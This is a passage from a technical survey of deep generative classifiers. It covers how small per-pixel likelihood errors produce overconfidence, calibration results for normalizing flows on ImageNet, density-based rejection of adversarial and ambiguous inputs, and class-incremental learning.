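Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, calculate how large the sum must be. With ten classes, a confidence of 99.999% requires a log-likelihood that exceeds every other class's by at most

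log 10 + log(0.99999/0.00001) = 2.3 + 11.5 = 13.8

(The paper gives about 6, the same gap in base-10 logarithms.) Spread over 3,072 values, the gap is only 0.0045 per value, about 0.2% of the average log-likelihood of a value in the paper's models. So a difference far too small to notice in any one pixel can make the posterior almost certain.

Small modelling errors accumulate in the same way when they are systematic, while random errors partly cancel out. If an image is equally likely under two classes but the model overrates one of them by 0.002 per value, the total error is 6.1, which raises the model's confidence from the correct 50% to 99.8%. For a color image of 256 × 256 pixels, an error of only 0.00003 per value would have the same effect.

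Generative training does little to correct such errors. Naming one of ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits, whereas the flow that Fetaya and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 needed about 10,700 bits to encode an image, so ignoring the label completely would worsen its score by only about 0.03%. The flow classified only 56.8% of images correctly. Adding a separate classification loss raised this to 83.2%, but the model then fitted the images slightly less well.

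*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) uses a diffusion language model to assign labels to text without further training. The model's raw scores were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error typically between 0.4 and 0.7, so the method has to correct them before use.

### A generative classifier with more honest confidence

Mackowiak and colleagues obtained better results with a normalizing flow on ImageNet. The flow converts each image into a vector, and each class has its own bell curve over these vectors, all with the same spread. The amount by which the flow stretches the space is the same for every class, so it cancels from the posterior, leaving only the distances from the vector to the class centers. Similar classes have overlapping curves, which keeps the classifier from being certain about them. For example, the expected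 uncertainty between "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" is about 20% by design.

They trained several versions with different weights on the classification loss. In the table, corruption error measures mistakes on images damaged by noise, blur, weather effects or compression, scaled so that the older network AlexNet scores 100. Overconfidence is the error rate among predictions with at least 99.7% confidence, divided by the expected 0.3%. The AUROC measures how well a typicality test based on the images' density separates corrupted images from clean ones.

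| Weight on classification | Accuracy | Corruption error | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 98.5 | 3.87 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 92.5 | 4.13 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 86.8 | 4.73 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 83.1 | 4.94 | 0.56 |
| Classification only | 76.3% | 83.4 | 5.12 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 78.2 | 6.75 | – |

The version that modelled images best was the least overconfident. It was wrong in about 1.2% of its most confident predictions, compared with 2.0% for the ResNet. But the version trained only to classify achieved more than half of this improvement, so much of it seems to come from the network's design rather than from modelling the inputs.

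These overconfidence figures are for ordinary test images. On corrupted images, the generative versions became more uncertain than the ResNet did, but they also made more mistakes, so some extra uncertainty was appropriate. The experiment doesn't show whether their confidence matched their accuracy when the inputs changed.

Detection varied widely with the type of corruption. With a classification weight of 2, the AUROC was 0.95 for random noise and 0.97 for fog, but 0.44 for changes in brightness and 0.31 for snow. All these images still belonged to known classes, so even perfect detection would not show that the classifier could flag images from a new class.

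### Earlier hopes for rejecting strange inputs

Interest in deep generative classifiers grew partly from work on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, replaced the independence assumption of naive Bayes with a variational autoencoder. They called the result a deep Bayes classifier and gave it three rules for rejecting inputs:

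- Reject x if p(x) is too low.
- Reject x if its joint density with the predicted label, p(x,y), is too low for that class.
- Reject x if its label probabilities differ too much from the average for training inputs with the predicted label.

The last rule needs only posteriors, so a discriminative classifier can use it too. The idea behind the rule based on p(x,y) is that if an attacker makes the system label a cat as a dog, a good model of dogs should give the image an unusually low density.

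Their classifiers resisted many attacks better than discriminative networks did, and the rules detected many of the attacks that succeeded. But these tests used handwritten digits and a version of CIFAR-10 with only airplanes and frogs. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, two of their main generative classifiers were less than 50% accurate even without an attack.

Fetaya and colleagues explain why the rule based on p(x,y) can fail on natural images. A log-likelihood gap of 13.8 between the right and wrong labels is enough for near-certainty, but log-likelihoods vary far more than that from one image to another. An image paired with the wrong label therefore doesn't have an unusual log-likelihood, even when the classifier gives the right label a much higher probability.

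They also tested ambiguous inputs, made by gradually blending two images from different classes. A good model should give the half-and-half mixtures a low density. The model did so with MNIST digits, where every blend passed as a real image in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. With CIFAR-10 photographs, every blend passed in all 1,179 pairs, although the same threshold rejected 21% of real test images. The blends had a slightly higher average density than the originals. This fits the earlier finding that low-variance images get high densities, because averaging two unrelated images reduces their variance.

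Fetaya and colleagues placed MNIST digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10 photographs. Their model classified 98% of the digits correctly but again gave the blends high densities. The backgrounds contain most of the information in these images, so the density depends mainly on them and only slightly on the digit.

They prove that even a nearly perfect generative classifier can be open to attack. In their high-dimensional example, 99.9% of class 0 lies in a thin shell between distances 1 and 1.01 from the origin, and the other 0.1% lies in the region it encloses. A model that spreads class 0 evenly over the whole ball fits well, because in 3,072 dimensions the shell makes up all but about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume. But if a millionth of class 1 also lies in the enclosed region, the model will confidently label everything there as class 1, although class 0 is a thousand times more common there.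 An attacker can move almost any point of class 0 into this region by shifting it by at most 0.01. The shift raises the point's density under the model, so a density threshold won't catch it.

### New classes

None of these experiments shows that a generative classifier reliably flags new classes. The work on diffusion and autoregressive classifiers mostly measures accuracy on known classes, and these classifiers choose the label with the lowest error, however large that error is. A system could reject an image when even the lowest error is high, but this amounts to a density threshold. Diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 also assign higher densities to images of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data.

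Generative classifiers do have an advantage once someone has identified a new class. Each class has its own likelihood, so one can train a model of the new classes without retraining the old model. Chen and colleagues tested this on ten ImageNet classes, split into two groups of five. A ResNet-50 trained first on one group and then on the other was 82.4% accurate on the second group, but its accuracy on the first fell to zero. Two separately trained VAR models, used together, were 72.4% accurate on the first group and 82.4% accurate on the second.
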